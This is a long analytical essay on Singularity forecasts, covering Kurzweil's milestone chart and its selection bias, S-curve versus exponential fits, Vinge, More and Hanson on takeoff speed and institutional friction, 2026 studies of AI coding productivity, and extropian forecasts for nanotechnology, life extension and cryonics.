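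In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) drew the best-known chart of this kind, "Countdown to Singularity", from his own list of milestones, which runs from the origin of life to the personal computer. (The book thanks Max More and Damien Broderick among its expert readers.) For each milestone, the chart shows how long ago it happened and how many years passed before the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the number of years by ten. The points lie close to a straight line. Two billion years passed between the origin of life and complex cells, and only 14 between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

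Much of that straightness comes from the way the chart works. Each event and its successor are both in the past, so the wait between them can't be longer than the first event's age. Suppose that each successor comes somewhere between a tenth and nine-tenths of the way to the present. For events of a given age, the waits then vary by a factor of nine at most, while the ages on the chart vary by a factor of more than a hundred million, so the points look like a line. Kurzweil's two examples are the beginning of life, roughly four billion years before he wrote, and the personal computer, about thirty years before. In both cases, the next event came about halfway to the present.

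Someone compiling a list of major events can produce this line from a history with no acceleration. Suppose that equally important events have happened every ten years for the past 10,000 years. The compiler keeps three events from the last century, three from the 900 years before that, three from the 9,000 years before that, and the first event.

| Years ago | Years until the next event on the list |
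|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,360 |
| 4,640 | 2,490 |
| 2,150 | 1,150 |
| 1,000 | 540 |
| 460 | 240 |
| 220 | 120 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 50 | 30 |
| 20 | 10 |

The wait between each event and the next is about half the event's age, so the points form a nearly straight line on Kurzweil's chart. The compiler has kept about one in three of the recent events and one in three hundred of the oldest.

Real compilers have good reasons to do something similar, because recent events left better records and readers recognise them. People also divide recent history more finely. Kurzweil counts the computer and the personal computer as two events, but agriculture, which took thousands of years to spread, as one. If a compiler keeps the same number of events from each tenfold span of time, the number per year is proportional to 1/(T − x), which fits the function in the FAQ, with T equal to the year the compiler is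 writing.

Comparing lists from different periods would test for this. If selection produces the curve, a list compiled in 1800 should give a T near 1800, and one compiled in 1900 a T near 1900. If history really is hyperbolic, both should give the same later date. Alexander claims that world output passes a similar test, because a Roman, a medieval Burgundian and a Victorian would all have predicted the early twenty-first century from the data of their own times. He makes the trend sound steadier than it was, since Roodman's date moved from 2031 to 2047 with only 19 more years of data. But output, unlike a list of events, does not depend on anyone's opinion of which events were important.

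Kurzweil replied that the line does not depend on his own choice of events. He combined fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. They disagreed about events and dates, which made the line thicker but did not change its direction. This is a good answer to the charge that he picked events to suit himself, but it does not address a bias that all the compilers shared, and nearly all of them had looked back from about the same time.

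The lists were also less independent than they seemed. In *The Singularity Myth*, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2006) explains that Kurzweil took them from two of Modis's articles. Modis had collected fourteen sets of milestones, and only Sagan's covered the whole period from the Big Bang to the internet with dates. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer had supplied a complete list without dates, so Modis added them. Another set was Modis's own guesses, and the other twelve had heavily influenced both of these sets. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had put online. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was the average of thirteen of the others.

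Modis had made his own forecasts from these lists. He had fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to them and preferred the S-curve, partly because it fitted slightly better. By 2006 he thought the data were too uncertain for anyone to take either fit seriously.

The blogger Kevin Drum agreed with Kurzweil about intelligent machines, but he noticed that the milestone chart stopped about thirty years before the present. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that world-changing inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. He asked why the Singularity was then still forty years away.

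Kurzweil answered by email that nobody can validly extend a line on this kind of chart. On a logarithmic scale of years before the present, each step to the right divides the time by ten, so the line never reaches today and the chart cannot show future dates. To project a trend, a forecaster should plot calendar years on an ordinary scale and show that the trend will not run into a limit. He had drawn the milestone chart only to show that progress had accelerated in the past.

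He was right about the mathematics, but it means that the chart called "Countdown to Singularity" cannot give a date. The chart also gives only weak support to the narrower claim, because a biased list of events can produce the same line. Some of the acceleration is surely real, since historians are unlikely to have overlooked dozens of inventions as important as farming in the hundred thousand years before it. But the chart cannot show how much of the line comes from history and how much from the compilers' choice of events.

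### When does an S-curve look like an exponential?

Even with good data on the right quantity, a forecaster still has to choose a formula. Suppose that something starts at 1 and doubles every two years. If E is the value of this exponential, the logistic curve that begins in the same way and has a ceiling K is

L = E / (1 + E/K).

When E is small compared with K, the denominator is almost exactly 1, so the two curves nearly coincide. In the table, the ceiling is 1,000.

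| Year | Exponential | Logistic | How far below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| 6.6 | 10 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 10 | 32 | 31 | 3% |
| 13.3 | 100 | 91 | 9% |
| 16 | 256 | 204 | 20% |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 | 97% |

When the exponential reaches 100, the logistic is only 9 per cent below it. A forecaster would find the difference even harder to see, because the growth rate has to be estimated from the same data. An exponential that doubles every 2.04 years instead of every two matches the logistic at year 0 and year 13.3, and stays within about 4 per cent of it between those years. Von Foerster's population estimates typically differed from his curve by 7 per cent, so data of that quality would not distinguish the two curves. By year 30, however, this exponential is about 27 times the logistic.

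Early data are even less useful for locating the ceiling. A curve with a ceiling of a million would fit the first 13 years as well as one with no ceiling, and its midpoint would fall in year 40 instead of year 20.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) tried to avoid this problem. He argued that no natural growth is exponential forever and that a process cannot seriously affect society until it has reached about a tenth of its final size. If computing was already transforming the world, as Kurzweil believed, it therefore had roughly a tenfold increase left. In 2006, Modis had allowed for a factor of up to 100.

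The later record of computing contradicts both limits. Kurzweil's formula for the twentieth century gives about 5 × 10¹⁰ operations a second for $1,000 in 2005, when he thought the explosive phase was beginning. *Halfway to the Singularity* gives about 10¹⁴ for 2023, some 2,000 times as much. Modis based his rule on three examples (American oil production, world population and Moore's law) and chose for himself when each began to matter. He also had to assume the ceiling for Moore's law.

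Not all growth follows a single logistic curve. A logistic's percentage growth rate falls from the start, but the world population's growth rate rose for centuries before peaking in the 1960s. Modis's logistic is an excellent fit to population, but it starts in 1900 and needs a constant added to it. In 2006 he expected a ceiling of 9 billion people, while the United Nations now expects a peak of about 10.3 billion.

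Modis had a better point about how Kurzweil judged his fits. Kurzweil printed a correlation coefficient beside each exponential, but a value close to 1 doesn't prove a good fit, because it can occur even when the data bend steadily away from the curve. When Modis compared the errors for US output, an S-curve did about three times better than an exponential. That is evidence against the exponential, but weak evidence for a ceiling. Growth by a constant amount each year, which Jones and colleagues found in productivity, would also fall below an exponential, and it has no ceiling.

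### Can one S-curve take over from another?

Kurzweil accepted that every technology follows an S-curve. But he argued that progress speeds up because each stage of evolution, biological or technological, is created using the products of the one before. He called this the law of accelerating returns. In his view, people switch to a new method when the old one reaches its limit, and the series of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. He counted five methods of computing since the 1890 American census: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected integrated circuits to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace them, and listed optical, DNA and quantum computing among the other candidates.

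This is a serious reply, because the computing record does continue through four changes of method, but it assumes a lot about timing. If each method allows a thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings, and each doubling takes two years, a successor has to be ready every twenty years. By then it has to match the old method on price and have room for another thousandfold improvement. If one successor comes ten years late, computing falls behind the trend by a factor of 32 and every later date is delayed by ten years.

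Four successful changes in one field are also a small sample, and a favourable one, because Kurzweil chose to study computing for its continued growth. According to Chislenko, population growth had slowed down, and then energy use had too. Modis added that a series of S-curves sits within a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Kurzweil agreed that the limits of matter and energy would eventually stop the growth, but thought this was a couple of centuries away. If both are right, the larger curve exists but gives no information about the dates in dispute.

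Kurzweil also gave a mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W the knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V, because better computers help people to design the next ones. Together these give

dV/dt = kV,

where k is a constant. This is ordinary exponential growth, the borderline case where f is 2 in the earlier analysis of recursive Moore's law. It therefore depends on each doubling of V needing exactly twice as much new knowledge as the last.

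The data, however, showed the doubling time getting shorter. Kurzweil therefore added spending on computers, N, and assumed that it grows exponentially too:

dV/dt = kNV.

The percentage growth rate of V now rises with the budget, which produces what he called double exponential growth. The doubling time keeps shrinking, but V is still finite in every year, so the model has no finite-time singularity. (The solution he printed is an exponential of t², which grows more slowly, but his equations do lead to a double exponential.) The extra acceleration comes entirely from the growing budget. Spending on computers cannot outgrow the economy forever, and once the budget levels off, the doubling time stops shrinking.

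Kurzweil applied a similar idea to progress as a whole. He estimated that its rate doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. That figure comes from counting each decade at the rate it reaches at its end. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is nearer 15,000. A much bigger problem is that a "year of progress" can be measured only by the time between major changes of method, and that time depends on which changes whoever compiles the list decides to count.

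### Does an exponential have a special point?

Kurzweil often wrote about the "knee" of an exponential, where slow growth seems to become explosive. Modis pointed out that the knee has no fixed position. He drew the same exponential four times with different vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7.

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argued in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that an exponential curve seems to shoot up at the present whenever it is drawn. If something doubles every two years, it stood at 3 per cent of today's value ten years ago and a tenth of 1 per cent twenty years ago. On an ordinary graph whose top is today's value, the curve therefore looks flat for a long time and then almost vertical at the present. Someone who draws the graph again in ten years will see exactly the same shape, and the part that looks vertical today will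 look flat. Kelly called the Singularity "a traveling mirage that moves along with us", and imagined Benjamin Franklin plotting the pace of change in 1800 and concluding that it was about to happen.

This is correct for exponentials, but Kelly also applied it to the milestone chart, where a straight line describes a hyperbola that becomes infinite at the moment from which the compiler counts back. If selection produces the line, that moment moves forward with each new compiler, as Kelly said. A real hyperbola has the same date no matter who plots it or when, so it is not a mirage in this sense. Recursive Moore's law, for example, would put infinite speed in the same year whether someone plotted it after one doubling or ten.

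In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) replies that an exponential looks the same at every point, but its effects differ. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. The internet's later growth from 10 million to 80 million changed the world, though both increases were three doublings and look identical on a logarithmic chart.

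This is a good defence of the idea that smooth growth can have sudden effects. But the date depends on the level at which the effects begin, and that level can't be read from the curve. With the internet, people learned the level afterwards. Someone in the 1980s who knew that the network doubled every year, but thought it would become important at 100,000 computers instead of 10 million, would have been almost seven years too early.

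Kelly later accepted something close to Kurzweil's point. In 2026 a reader told him that his argument worked for rates of change, but that the Singularity was about phase transitions, in which the rules change abruptly although the underlying quantity changes smoothly. Water on a stove, for example, heats steadily, and the earlier temperature readings don't show that it will boil at 100 degrees. Kelly agreed that he had conflated the two ideas and said that a phase transition could come "any day now". Kelly's argument therefore removes one reason for expecting a Singularity at a particular time, but it gives no reason to think that superintelligence is impossible or far away.

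### Can anyone reach the horizon?

Michael Lorrey had made a different argument that the Singularity never arrives. In a September 1998 post in Finney and colleagues, he wrote that it "is ALWAYS in the future", using the word to mean a Prediction Horizon. He argued that as people approach a future that now seems incomprehensible, they use technology to become more intelligent and so can see further. He expected them to still think of themselves as ordinary humans and of the superhuman as yet to come. He thought the civilisation of the internet was already beyond the horizon for some people alive in 1998.

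Vinge agreed that "horizon" better describes what a person who became greater than human would see, and that the word has the advantage of implying that change continues. He still preferred "singularity". People had coped with earlier horizons because human minds are flexible, but he thought the coming change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He also objected that "horizon" suggests the same person travels towards it and arrives. He compared the change to an embryo becoming a child, who could be called an enhanced embryo, though so much has changed that the description seems wrong.

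Lorrey's argument also depends on how fast the horizon recedes, which he did not specify. Suppose a forecaster in 1998 could see 37 years ahead, to 2035. If people can always see 37 years ahead, the horizon in 2026 is 2063 and nobody ever reaches it. But if faster change shortens the view by six months every year, the horizon moves forward only six months a year, and people reach it in 2072. Lorrey assumed that growing intelligence would always lengthen the view enough to prevent this. That might be true of people who enhance themselves, but anyone who doesn't could still reach a point where they understand very little. His argument also doesn't affect forecasts of the first superintelligence, whose arrival would have a date even if nobody felt they had crossed a horizon.

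### What would make an extrapolation worth trusting?

A doctor can forecast a child's adult height from a few measurements, which Chislenko's giraffe calculation failed to do. Doctors know why growth stops, they always measure the same thing, and they have checked their method on many children who have finished growing, so they know how large its errors usually are. Forecasters of the Singularity have only one civilisation to study, and it has not finished growing. They can still give a mechanism, choose in advance what to measure, state the error and test the forecast on later data.

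The mechanism has to explain both why the quantity grows and why the predicted event should follow. Kurzweil's model explains the growth of computing, given the assumptions about knowledge and spending described above. Time's 1966 model failed to explain why the event it predicted should follow from the growth.

A forecast date can be very uncertain even when the curve fits the past well. Suppose that computing power doubles every 18 months to two years, and that some event requires ten to twenty more doublings. The event is then between 15 and 40 years away. Even that range doesn't account for the chance that growth slows or that computing power is not what matters. The small error reported for a fitted curve usually leaves out all of these uncertainties.

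Kurzweil published forecasts that people could check, but he changed the unit of measurement, which spoiled the test. His formula, which matched a century of data on computing, gives about 10¹⁶ operations a second for $1,000 in 2023, a hundred times the figure in his later data. Even steady growth at the formula's rate for 2000 would have given about 10¹⁵, so the predicted acceleration seems not to have happened. But his figures from 2000 onwards are for a special kind of calculation, a simplified imitation of the connections between neurons, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary computing. That difference could account for the whole shortfall. Forecasters need to fix the unit beforehand to be able to tell whether growth slowed or the measure changed.

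Milestones are harder still to test. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis revisited his old lists after twenty more years. The exponential curve had predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, with each wait about half as long as the one before, so infinitely many should have arrived by about 2022. Modis saw none of the three. His S-curve put the next milestone around 2033, and he thought it could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. He took this as confirming that there was no need to expect a Singularity.

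The infinite series certainly failed. But Modis himself judged that nothing since 1995 was important enough to count, and others might count the smartphone or the first large language models. A burst of AI advances in 2033 would also fit the expectations of people who predict a Singularity at least as well as it would fit his. To make 2033 a real test, he would have to say now which achievements would count as the milestone and what should happen afterward if he is right and they are wrong.

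## Would institutions and markets slow the change?

A forecaster who knew the date of the first superintelligence would still have to estimate how soon the rest of the world would change. Max More thought this change would take much longer than Vinge expected, because a new mind would have to work through companies, markets, laboratories and other people.

### More's two doubts

In his comment for the 1998 debate, More rejected two assumptions he found in Vinge's account. One is that superintelligence follows quickly and almost automatically once machines reach human level. The other is that everything then changes within hours, days or at most a few weeks.

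More thought that enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries. He had no doubt that people would eventually build a machine with human-level intelligence, and he accepted that faster hardware would make it think faster, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. But as Vinge had said, a dog that thinks very fast still can't play chess. A sped-up human mind would keep its limited imagination and its trouble with long chains of reasoning. To build something smarter, it would need better ideas about intelligence, and More saw no reason why thinking faster would produce them. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and had not yet raised anyone above it. A community of researchers can also match one fast thinker by dividing up the work.

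The comparison with cognitive scientists is the weakest part of this argument. Programmers routinely copy a program, change one part and run it again to see whether it works better, which cognitive scientists can't do with a brain. Human-level programs could also be copied much faster than a research community can grow. Max More partly allowed for this, since he expected millions of fast human-level minds working together to bring "impressively swift improvements", but he didn't expect a break in history.

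Max More doubted even more strongly that a superintelligence would transform the world at once. To achieve anything, it would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. Unless nanotechnology and advanced robots already existed, physical changes would take time too. He thought computer scientists found an overnight transformation easier to imagine than economists did. His example was office computers. Businesses had used them for decades, but productivity had apparently begun to improve only in the previous few years, as companies reorganised their work around them.

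More thought the speed of change would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everyone else. One or a few would hardly affect the economy. If people became superintelligent by joining with machines, which he thought most likely, the ability could spread quickly and progress would speed up more. He still expected a Surge, in which the old rules would not suddenly stop applying.

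More gave no growth rate for the Surge, so it is hard to tell which outcomes would prove him wrong. If world output began to double every two years instead of about every 19, people could reasonably disagree about whether to call it a Surge or a Singularity.

### How much friction would it take?

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a similar objection. He wrote that a "simple resistive term", which represents friction in an equation of motion, can make any singularity non-singular, and that there is always such a term. He meant breakdowns, power failures and the anger of people left behind, from whom a superhuman minority would still have to protect its supply of physical necessities.

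But friction does not always prevent a singularity. The hyperbola in the first section's table, which grows at the rate 0.02X², becomes infinite in year 50. Subtracting a drag of 0.01X halves the initial growth rate, but X still becomes infinite, in year 69, because the drag rises only in proportion to X while the growth it opposes rises with the square of X. A drag of 0.0002X³ lowers initial growth only from 2 per cent to 1.98, but it makes X level off at 100. Breakdowns that increase in proportion to the amount of machinery would therefore delay Benford's singularity without preventing it. A fixed wait, like the six months of building and testing in the chip example, rules out infinite speed on any date.

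Vinge thought superhumans would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the people who stayed behind. If he was right, human resistance could slow only the early part of the change.

Hanson objected that if minds get faster once, some kinds of production become cheaper and world output jumps, but output does not grow any faster afterwards. Suppose that thinking accounts for 30 per cent of all costs and becomes ten times cheaper. Total costs fall by 27 per cent, so the same resources produce 37 per cent more. If companies take ten years to make the change, an economy that was growing by 3 per cent a year grows by about 6.3 per cent a year for a decade and then returns to 3 per cent. Making thinking ten times cheaper again adds less than 4 per cent to output, because thinking is by then such a small part of total costs.

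This example looks much like More's Surge, but it assumes a fixed number of workers. Hanson expected spurts of growth if uploading removed the biological limits on how fast people can reproduce. An employer could then add workers as quickly as it could buy computers to run them, and growth could stay high as long as the copying continued.

### Ideas that arrive too fast

Hal Finney accepted that society would lag behind technology, and thought the lag might cause trouble. In a post in Finney and colleagues, he imagined new ideas coming out of laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. Some people would push ahead as fast as they could, some would hang back, and others would try to hold society together. He called this "social shear". Economic growth might then be a poor measure of progress, because many new ideas would not yet have affected the economy.

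Hanson answered that growth had long worked this way. People had always had far more ideas than they could implement, and the rate at which they could absorb change had long limited growth. This is a good reason to doubt that a sudden increase in ideas would bring a similar increase in output. But it doesn't address Finney's worry about division, because average growth could stay at 3 per cent a year while a few companies or governments gained abilities that nobody else had.

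Anders Sandberg doubted that a small group could get far ahead of everyone else. Advanced projects need specialists in many fields, so a group has to be fairly large to keep developing technology on its own. He guessed that the minimum was between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. New technologies also seemed to be spreading faster than older ones had. In the 1980s, Swedes called the mobile phone a "yuppie's teddy bear" because almost nobody but the rich had one, but by the time Sandberg wrote, a sizeable share of the population did. His estimate of the minimum size assumes that the specialists are human, though. If a group could copy a machine that was expert in any field it needed, far fewer people might be enough.

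Vinge replied that rich places had sometimes fallen behind because they were reluctant to scrap old infrastructure. But he expected new technologies to be so much better and so easy to install that people would have to adopt them, even if this was a disaster for the owners of the old ones. He also thought there might be something like a third world scattered everywhere, "perhaps even city block by city block", with acute social strains. Finney also expected conflict, but Vinge thought adoption would be quick.

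### What Vinge would have bet on

Vinge hoped More was right about the pace. He thought a slow transition, or "soft takeoff", would be much safer than a "hard takeoff", in which machines go far beyond the human level almost at once. But he did not expect a soft takeoff. On 15 September 1998 he ranked the possible outcomes, though he admitted it was foolish to bet. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff from "fine-grained" computing, in which many small processors work together over networks. The second was no Singularity at all, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software. He ranked two outcomes joint third: intelligence amplification, in which computers make their users more intelligent, and "Metaman", in which people and their machines gradually form a single global organism.

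Vinge gave no probabilities with his ranking, so we can't tell whether he thought a very hard takeoff more likely than not. His two leading outcomes are near opposites, and the difference between them depends on software. In his reply to More, he had imagined a "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If computers doubled in power every two years, software would improve by the same fixed amount each time. Vinge offered this as the explanation analysts might give in 2050 if no Singularity had happened, and did not claim it was true.

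Vinge also suggested how to tell which outcome was more likely. If programmers kept engineering systems that behave in fully predictable ways, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable methods borrowed from biology, the Singularity was more likely, and in ten or fifteen years "animals" might be the best description of the most powerful systems. This took longer than he thought, but the language models of the 2020s fit the description fairly well. Their makers train networks loosely modelled on neurons and often can't predict what the result will do. That makes Murphy's Counterpoint less likely than it seemed in 1998, but it doesn't affect More's objection, which was about what happens after the software works.

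Damien Sullivan argued that institutions had already created something superhuman. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet a company can build one because language, money, writing and law let thousands of people work together. He thought direct links between brains would change individual lives enormously but add little to what organisations could already do. People might even dissolve into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist noticed only a modest increase in national output.

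### More's restatement and the productivity figures

More returned to the subject in June 2025 with *Putting Brakes on the Singularity*, the first essay in a series, and published *The Non-Singular Singularity* that August. He kept the main argument from 1998 and added examples. Businesses had been slow to make good use of electricity, and later of personal computers. Software for sharing customer records works only if salespeople trust one another enough to give up their leads. Regulations differ between countries, and many people distrust new technology. He also asks in the series whether people could keep accelerating change while avoiding an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon.

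One reader questioned whether change was accelerating at all, saying that US productivity had grown by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79 per cent between 1985 and 2020. Max More agreed that there was no trend towards faster economic growth. AI might change that, he wrote, but "so far we have seen no sign". He added that many people who expect a Singularity expect a sudden break in the trend, and steady growth beforehand does not rule that out.

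The reader's figures work out to growth of 2.1 per cent a year for the earlier period and 1.7 for the later one. The reader also claimed that, for any two consecutive periods of equal length since 1950, growth was faster in the earlier one. That may be an overstatement, because the decline was uneven. The reader gave growth of 39 per cent for 1990 to 2005 and 21 per cent for 2005 to 2020, which leaves about 6 per cent for 1985 to 1990. Growth rose from about 1.2 per cent a year in the late 1980s to 2.2 per cent over the next fifteen years, and then fell to 1.3. In 1998, More had noticed part of this rise. The rise and fall look like Hanson's one-time gain, in which growth speeds up as offices reorganise around computers and then slows again, though the 2008 financial crisis may also have contributed to the fall.

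All of these figures stop in 2020, before most companies had used a language model, so they can't show what AI has done to productivity since.

### Where did the extra code go?

Software is a good test of More's argument, because programmers adopted AI early and few regulations stand in their way. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and measured how their output changed after they began using AI, compared with similar developers. Tools that suggest code as the programmer types raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40 per cent. The total increase was 140 per cent with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180 per cent with agents that work on their own.

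Far less of this reached users. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that software releases rose by only about 30 per cent. For agents that work alongside the programmer, IT Brew reports 741 per cent more lines of code, 65 per cent more requests to add code to a project, and 20 per cent more releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

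Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found an even smaller effect at the level of whole companies. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, their data covered more than 700 software companies from 2021 to March 2026. Companies produced 30 per cent more code after introducing AI agents, but the number of tasks and major features they completed did not change by a statistically significant amount. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time to review a change and add it to the product rose from 7 days to 10.5. Reviewers asked for corrections nearly twice as often, and the share of employees who did reviews rose by 14 per cent.

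This is the kind of delay More predicted, but it arose because people had to check what the agents had written, not because companies were reluctant to adopt the technology. Some 95 per cent of them had introduced agents. More's point about reorganisation also has some support from MIT Sloan (2026), which reports that the organisations that get lasting value from AI are those that most support staff who experiment with it, not necessarily those with the best technology.

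Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This is a low figure, which means that more of one is of little use without more of the other. Economists often describe such a case with the formula

R = (a·C⁻³ + (1 − a)·H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where R is the number of releases, C is the amount of coding, H is the remaining human work, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. R, C and H all start at 1. As a rough illustration, suppose that coding rises by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent, while human work stays the same. Then a is about 0.57, and even unlimited coding would raise releases by only 33 per cent. The developers would already have had nearly all of the benefit that faster coding can bring.

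But if AI also made the remaining human work go twice as fast, releases would rise to 2.3 times their original level. The ceiling comes from work that AI does not yet speed up, so the studies can't show what more capable systems would do. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* argues that much of this work will remain with people, because better AI alone will not be enough to automate deciding what to build or delivering the result. The researchers in Eastwood's article expect AI to deal with the bottlenecks as it improves. Code review has moved some way in that direction. By March 2026, 80 per cent of the companies in the Harvard study used AI for some of their code review, and agents wrote 23 per cent of the review comments.

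New companies might also avoid the delay by organising their work around more capable AI from the start, instead of adding it to teams of people. They would still need money, customers and, for physical products, factories and materials. The software studies don't show how long getting these would take, because a finished program costs almost nothing to copy and needs no factory.

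## What became of the forecasts for nanotechnology, long life and space?

The extropians expected this difference between programs and factories to disappear, because molecular nanotechnology would let a factory copy itself. In mid-1995, *Extropy* published "Future Forecasts", in which seven people estimated when various technologies would arrive. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the magazine, names them as Benford, Drexler, Max More, Szabo, the computer scientist Mark Miller, the futurist FM-2030 and Stephen Bridge, who ran the cryonics company Alcor. In *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, Tabarrok (2023) introduces his review of the forecasts with two of the developments they tried to date, indefinite biological lifespans and "reproducing asteroid eaters". Neither exists in late 2026, so any forecast that put them earlier was wrong, though later dates can't be judged yet.

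Most of these hopes depended on nanotechnology. Even uploading needed it, for finer instruments to scan the brain and faster computers to run the model. A delay in nanotechnology would delay the technologies that depended on it, so several failed dates may reflect one mistake about when nanotechnology would arrive.

### Why nanotechnology seemed close

A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. A machine that placed a million atoms a second would need 1.6 billion years to assemble it. If the machine consisted of a billion atoms and could copy itself, it would finish its first copy in about 17 minutes, and then both machines would make copies. After 46 doublings, which would take about 13 hours, the machines would together weigh more than a gram. A forecaster who reasoned this way had to date only the building of the first machine that could copy itself.

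Krieger and colleagues thought biology had already proved that such machines were possible. Some bacteria reproduce in fifteen minutes, and the same kind of molecular machinery builds redwoods and blue whales. They also relied on *Nanosystems*, in which Drexler examined heat, quantum uncertainty and other possible causes of failure and found no serious barrier. And researchers at IBM had already moved xenon atoms one at a time to spell out the company's name.

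These were good reasons to take the idea seriously, but they did not show how to build the first machine. A bacterium makes a limited range of molecules in water, whereas the extropians wanted a desktop factory that could make anything physically possible. Precision would also have to improve enormously, because a machine that misplaces one atom in a thousand would make a million mistakes in a copy with a billion atoms.

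The FAQ's answer on nanotechnology says it could arrive "in as little as ten years", barring world wars and economic upheavals, but the writer's own guess was 20 or 25. The answer is undated, but it mentions an event of 1992 and describes the current spending of MITI, a Japanese ministry that existed until 2001. The writer's guess therefore points to some time between 2012 and 2025.

Drexler had given an even looser date. According to COMPUTE!'s *Editor's Notes* (1987), he expected molecular engineering and AI to produce a "Genie Machine" within 20 years, "give or take a decade or two". That means about 2007, or anywhere from 1987 to 2027 at the widest.

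Neither forecast came with a calculation like the one for computing power. Tim May, another member of the circle, explained that such a calculation would have to account for funding. He thought the main obstacle was finding profitable uses for the intermediate technologies, so that each step could pay for the next. If there are five steps and each takes four years, the whole programme takes 20 years. If two of the steps produce nothing that anyone will buy, and each waits ten years for other funding, it takes 40, even though the physics is the same.

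### What can people build from atoms?

Chemists have learned to build some things with nearly atomic precision, mostly by letting molecules assemble themselves. In 2006 Paul Rothemund folded a long strand of DNA into chosen shapes, using short strands to hold it in place. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins that do not exist in nature. In these methods, the random motion of molecules in a liquid brings the parts together. Designers choose which parts will stick, but no machine places each part.

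Researchers have also become better at moving single atoms by machine. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull individual silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back, by mechanical force alone. This is closer to Drexler's proposal, but one tip moving a few atoms is still very far from a machine that makes a billion correct placements and builds another machine like itself, which nobody has made.

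May was right to ask who would pay, but the lack of profitable steps was only part of the problem. Manufacturers have earned a great deal from chips with extremely small features and from tiny fat particles that carry vaccines into cells, but they mostly spent the money on improving those products. Such work brings an assembler closer only if it requires the same skills as building one.

### How much longer do people live?

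"Indefinite lifespan" usually means that the risk of death stops rising with age. If that risk stayed at 0.1 per cent a year, people would live another 1,000 years on average, but accidents would still eventually kill them.

The date depends heavily on whether one counts the first treatment that stops ageing in a laboratory animal, the first that does so in people, or the first person to reach 150. Even a 70-year-old kept alive by a perfect treatment since 1995 would be only 101 now. The oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment, died in 1997 at 122.

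Average lifespan has risen slowly. US life expectancy at birth rose from 75.8 years in 1995 to 79.0 in 2024, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a gain of about 40 days per year. For people to stay ahead of ageing, their remaining life expectancy would have to grow by about a year every year.

Ordinary medical progress is unlikely to add many decades to human life, because an adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. If doctors halved the risk at every adult age, people would gain only about eight years. Adding 80 years would require ten halvings, or about a thousandfold reduction. The extropians understood that better treatments for one disease after another would not be enough, so they put much of their faith in cell repair.

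Other people had reached the same hope by extending curves. In *PREDICTION*, Gregory Sullivan (1996) reminded the Extropians list of a 1961 article by the writer G. Harry Stine as an example of naive extrapolation. Stine's curves showed vehicles reaching nearly infinite speed by 1982 and people born after 2000 living forever, barring accidents. In 1982 astronauts flew no faster than the Apollo crews had in 1969. The lifespan forecast has already failed for people born after 2000 who have died of disease, but nobody yet knows how long the others will live.

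Max More became more cautious than the 1995 exercise might suggest. In 1998 he complained that a reporter had misrepresented him. He had told her that he would not predict when a major breakthrough in life extension would come, because it depended on discoveries whose timing nobody could foresee. *The Problem with Futurism*, a reply on the list, suggested that she had seen a stereotype and ignored his attempt to be an exception. It added that people who want attention make extreme claims about the future, and the media report those claims. Press coverage is therefore a poor guide to what the extropians typically expected.

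### Can a frozen brain wait?

Cryonics was supposed to make the date of a cure for ageing less important, because people who died too early could be kept at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Alcor's Cryonics magazine (1995) predicted that molecular repair devices would cure ageing and revive them. Krieger and colleagues admitted that freezing cracked the tissue. But they thought that most of the cracks ran between cells and that the pieces fitted together like a jigsaw puzzle, so a sufficiently precise machine could repair the damage.

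The nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle summed up the decision whether to sign up for cryonics in a table. People who sign up live if cryonics works and die if it does not, while people who do not sign up die either way. Signing up therefore seems to have no downside.

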